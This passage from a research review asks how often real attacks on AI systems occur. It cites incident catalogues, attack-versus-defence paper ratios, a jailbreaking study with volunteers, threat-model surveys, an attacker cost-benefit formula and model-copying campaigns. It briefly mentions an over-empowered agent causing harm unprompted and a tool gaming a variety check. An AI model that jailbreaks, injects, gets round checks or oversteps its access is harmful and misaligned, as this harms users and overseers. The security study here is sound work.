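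MITRE, an American research organisation, collects case studies in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies in September 2025, and EC-Council, a security training company, later counted 57. Much of this increase probably comes from extra effort to collect cases rather than from growth in attacks, since Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a joint project with 16 companies for more than 20 new case studies.

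ATLAS now also labels the maturity of each technique, separating those that have worked only in research or demonstrations from those that attackers have used. The labels help defenders choose what to fix first, but they don't measure how common each motive is. One confirmed use is enough for a technique to count as used by attackers, and a thief and a prankster may use the same technique.

### The top risk with few recorded incidents

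In August 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a community that publishes security guidance for generative AI, released a new list of the ten greatest risks to language-model applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this one also used records of real incidents (Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). The project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter.

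Prompt injection ranked first, as in previous editions, but would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident records.

OWASP argues that the count of injections is low because security teams fight them hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This may be partly why, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites studies that found attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than a sophisticated attack on a model.

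The number of blocked attempts would help decide between these explanations. Many blocked injections for every successful one would support OWASP's explanation, while few attempts of any kind would suggest that criminals are still focused on other targets. Another problem is that the data come from vulnerability databases, which mainly describe weaknesses, so some of the 7,714 entries may be flaws that nobody exploited.

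The list also ranks risks rather than motives. The third is excessive agency, which means giving an AI more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. An attacker can exploit this, but an agent with too much access can also do harm without an attacker, as the Replit agent did.

### Attacks that leave no public record

Web scans are best at finding people who have to act in public. A website owner who wants to deter crawlers must put an instruction where crawlers will read it, while a thief can send one to a single mailbox. If 1,000 owners and 1,000 thieves each wrote one instruction, and researchers could see half of the owners' instructions but only 1% of the thieves', they would find 500 protective instructions and 10 criminal ones. Protection would appear 50 times as common as theft, although the two were equally common.

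Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login or forbid crawling. Google has left the injections on social media for a separate study. Even on the open web, a site can show its instruction only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and give an archive's crawler a harmless page.

Two of the seven motives hardly appear in the web scans. People who jailbreak a chatbot out of curiosity do it in a private conversation, and the public sees only the answers they choose to post, so curiosity could be the most common motive even though the scans rarely find it. Rivals and spies who copy a model send it millions of questions that look like normal use, and usually only the developer can see the pattern.

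Financial losses are probably undercounted too. A company that loses money to an injected instruction may choose not to report it, and a shopper whose assistant chose a worse product may never find out. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that harm from AI is so widely underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. AI developers could improve on that bound for attacks by regularly publishing how many attempts they block, sorted by apparent purpose, instead of only their most striking cases.

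## Does the research study the attacks that people actually make?

Companies publish so little about the attacks they face that researchers mostly choose their subjects based on other factors, such as what they can test and what a conference will accept. So far, researchers have written more about attacks than about defences.

### Counting attacks and defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) labelled the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security research as attacks, defences or neither, mostly from each work's title and the review's description of it. Without duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The imbalance was larger at security venues than at AI venues. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, had slightly more defences than attacks.

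The overall figure depends heavily on single reviews. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while a review of methods with mathematical guarantees cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out only the black-box review lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the other raises it to 1.92.

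Zhang also calculated ratios for 15 other surveys, which averaged 2.15 attacks per defence. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites five attacks per defence and another cites five defences per attack, their ratios average 2.6 attacks per defence, even though the two imbalances cancel out. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 attacks per defence.

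Some newer subjects have similar numbers of attack and defence papers. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar machines controlled by large AI models, found 58 attack papers and 61 defence papers up to mid-August 2026.

| Sample | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works cited in 16 reviews | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
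| Those from security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| Those from AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| 15 other surveys, added together | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |
| Survey of robots and similar machines | 58 | 61 | 0.95 |

Reviews take a long time to write and publish, so Zhang's sample contains little recent work. Some of the hand labels are also debatable. For example, Zhang counts tools that hide people from face recognition as attacks, although their users want protection. Attack papers probably do outnumber defence papers, but by a modest margin that varies with the subject.

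### Why attacks are easier to publish

Zhang thinks one reason for the imbalance between attack and defence research is that attack papers are held to a lower standard. An attack paper can succeed by making one version of one model fail under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to convince reviewers that a method will work on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models much slower or less accurate. Another reason is that companies often keep their defences secret, so the published record may understate how much defensive work exists.

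Researchers also have little reason to test their own defences hard. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, pointed out that someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. He and three colleagues had just broken all thirteen defences they had selected from the previous two years. Ten of the thirteen papers had included attacks designed against their own defence, but those attacks were too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already reported breaking seven of nine defences accepted at one conference, and Carlini found that the newer ones failed in much the same way.

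He estimated that each of the main AI conferences was receiving 50 to 100 new defences at the time. Few defences worked, however. Zhang's ratio counts only works that later reviews cite, so it may partly reflect how many defences people had stopped taking seriously.

Carlini also complained that reviewers rejected defences claimed to work only against limited attackers, which encouraged researchers to claim too much. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that work on language models may repeat these mistakes. *Position* (2025) argues that this work is making no progress, and adds that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure, so a successful defence is harder to define.

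Critics could reasonably object to Zhang that researchers have to find weaknesses before they can fix them, and that a premature defence may be worse than none. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when subjects such as altered images were no longer new. The survey of robots gives another reason to doubt the objection, since nearly all its papers date from 2024 or later and defences have kept pace with attacks from the start. It is harder to answer the objection that more papers of the same kind will not help if existing defences are too slow or expensive for companies to use.

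### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. The paper grew out of a seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* reports that a search of the AI Incident Database found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. The researchers then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for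 decades. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

This is good evidence that old tricks still work, but the sample could easily have missed a more sophisticated attack. If a phisher had computed a strong enough change to a page, the detector would have been confidently wrong, and the page would not have been among the uncertain ones sampled. On a slide near the end of their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

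Their argument about whole systems is stronger. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers blocked large-scale attacks, including the long runs of queries that many black-box methods need. The result was delayed and depended on several layers, so a spammer could not easily tell which part had caught a message. An attack that works on a model in isolation may never reach the model in a system like this.

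The team also checked 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none included the cost of people's time. Leaving out that cost can change which attack looks best. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 queries but submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

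Later reports from practice mostly agree. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point made earlier by Apruzzese and others that nobody has concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to evade a network detector, but it adds no new evidence. Meanwhile, the best-known gradient method for writing jailbreaks appears in more than 40% of the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected, though some of those papers may use it only for comparison.

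Glaze and Nightshade are one clear exception to the slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients." Both programs use gradients to work out how to alter a picture, and artists have downloaded them millions of times. Researchers built the method into free software, so artists can use it without knowing any calculus.

### What outsiders can reach

Attackers also need access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. The anonymous questionnaire, which ran from April to July 2023, had 43 questions, many about what outsiders could see or change. The team then compared the answers with the assumptions in research papers.

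Each of the six attacks considered was possible against at least some of the systems. But only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. The share that gave access to the inputs, with or without the model, was 34.6%. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data, yet nearly all the poisoning studies that one survey reviewed assumed that an attacker could alter at least a tenth of the training data.

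Grosse and colleagues also found a mismatch in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allowed it | Black-box evasion papers that needed it | Model extraction papers that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |

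The other 19.1% did not answer. Most papers studied attacks in the middle of the range, while most systems allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries. This mismatch makes the research look less realistic than it is, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. By these figures, such an attack would be feasible against about 24% of all the systems, and more than half of those that accepted queries at all.

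The survey has other limits. Respondents came mainly from Europe and North America, and they described only the access they knew about. The team also did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. These products, which the public queries constantly, have since become the main targets of research.

Some of the assumptions have also become more realistic. The 250-document backdoor of Souly and colleagues suggests that an attacker may not need a tenth of the data. Nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had made, so they could inherit a backdoor even if nobody tampered with their own data. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results. Job applicants who hide instructions in their CVs are in this position. Grosse and colleagues called for more research on attacks without feedback.

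### How much skill a jailbreak takes

A jailbreak doesn't need gradients or special access, but it might need skill. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested whether it does with 92 volunteers, half of whom rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story, with unlimited attempts. Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts.

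Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and the model refused. Many then made small changes, which also failed. Experts got detailed answers more often and were more likely to succeed in several ways, but many novices succeeded too. The novices used more varied disguises than the experts, who tended to copy well-known jailbreaks.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, though with 46 people in each group the test could have missed a modest benefit. Yu and colleagues had more success with a fully automated system, in which one language model rewrote each prompt and another judged the answers. Given 766 of the volunteers' failed prompts, the system turned 729 (about 95%) into prompts that worked.

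GPT-3.5 was much easier to jailbreak than the leading models of 2026, so these success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The volunteers also received a $15 gift card and ran no risk of punishment, so the study shows that ordinary people could jailbreak a popular chatbot, but not how many would have tried on their own.

### When an attack is worth the trouble

Whether people bother depends on what they expect to gain and lose. A simple rule is that an attack is worthwhile if

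*p* × *G* > *C* + *E*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from a success, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *E* is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment times its size. If one attempt reaches *N* targets, the left side becomes *N* × *p* × *G*.

Suppose a thief hides an instruction on a web page once, 1,000 agents read it, and it works 0.2% of the time. The thief can expect

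1,000 × 0.002 = 2

successes. If each brings in $50, the expected gain is $100. If the page costs $20 to set up and there is a 1% chance of losing $3,000 in a fine or a frozen account, then *C* + *E* is $50, and the attack pays. Against a single agent the expected gain would be ten cents. The thief needs more than 500 readers to make a profit.

Two successes is an average. If the agents respond independently, there is about a 14% chance that none of them obeys. If they all run the same model, their responses will be similar, so the thief is more likely to get either no successes or many.

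The rule also explains why a criminal might ignore a better method. Doubling the success rate to 0.4% would bring in another $100, less than a specialist would charge for a day's work. With a million readers, the same improvement would be worth $100,000. So we should expect sophisticated attacks mainly where one success is very valuable or one method reaches a huge number of targets.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula for computer crime in general, but without the penalty. They point out that breaking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than breaking one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrate on popular software.

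An attacker's gain need not be money. A troll can have an afternoon's fun with almost no effort or risk, and a state agency may value one secret enough to spend years pursuing it. The rule is least useful for comparing people with different motives, because nobody can measure amusement, protest and military intelligence on the same scale.

Companies make a similar calculation about defences. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider a model that is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and receives attacks in 1% of cases. They assume that every attack fools this model, that a hardened model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The hardened model is then worth using only if its accuracy is above

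95% − (95% × 1%) = 94.05%.

Hardening often reduces accuracy by more than that, so a company may sensibly prefer to require a login or check some results by hand. Hardening can be the better choice if an attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake, as it might for a bank that cannot recover a fraudulent loan.

### Does worst-case research anticipate attackers?

The usual argument for laboratory attacks is that security has to hold against future attackers. If researchers wait until criminals use a method, companies will already have built their products without protection against it. Many defences that were later broken had looked safe only because their inventors tested them against weak attacks, which supports this argument. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason that doesn't depend on criminals. Altered inputs expose a large difference between how people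 and machines make decisions, so resistance to them is a measure of progress in machine learning.

Researchers have had mixed success in anticipating real attacks. In 2023, they used hidden text to take over applications, and Anthropic reports that criminals have since used prompt injection to steal keys. Researchers have studied attacks that make small changes to images for even longer, but there is still little sign that criminals use them or poison commercial models.

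Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, chosen from MITRE's catalogue and well-known papers, and found that many lacked a plausible attacker. One used a patterned sticker on a hat to interfere with face recognition, but a person wearing it would attract attention. Another copied a commercial translation system, but the copy covered only one pair of languages, while the original supported over a hundred. The selection excluded attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the one on Tay, so the study was unlikely to find that simple methods were common.

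Raff and colleagues were less successful at forecasting copying. They called model theft unrealistic because a rival could more easily build its own model, and a thief would always be behind the original. Within months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were complaining of large copying campaigns. If the accusations are true, Raff and colleagues underestimated how much a rival gains from copying a model, even if it stays behind the original. They may also have overestimated the risk to the copier. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost, so a ban was only a minor setback.

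The researchers who studied extraction were right about the threat but often wrong about the details. They tried to keep the number of queries low, and Grosse and colleagues still thought many of their query counts were too high. But a company with money and thousands of accounts has little need to save queries. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used over 13 million exchanges.

Automation is making some laboratory methods more practical. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the slogan about gradients by noting that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that help. This takes more attempts, but that matters less if they are automated. The AI agents that rebuilt malware for a Russian espionage group did the same job as the methods in the papers, though as far as we know they computed no gradients.

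AI also reduces the cost of choosing and exploiting victims. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million Enron emails for passwords. One model found over 600, about twice as many as a conventional tool. The search cost between $60 and $100 with the cheapest models, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. This is a use of AI against people rather than an attack on AI, but it can make attacks on AI more worthwhile, because a thief who tricks an agent into handing over a mailbox can now afford to have every message read.

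It is harder to tell how much automation has changed attackers' behaviour overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers increasingly report attackers using their models, but that incident reports rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend. More automated attacks may not mean more kinds of attack. In the experiment that Zorz describes, one tool had a built-in check meant to force variety, but it passed the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.
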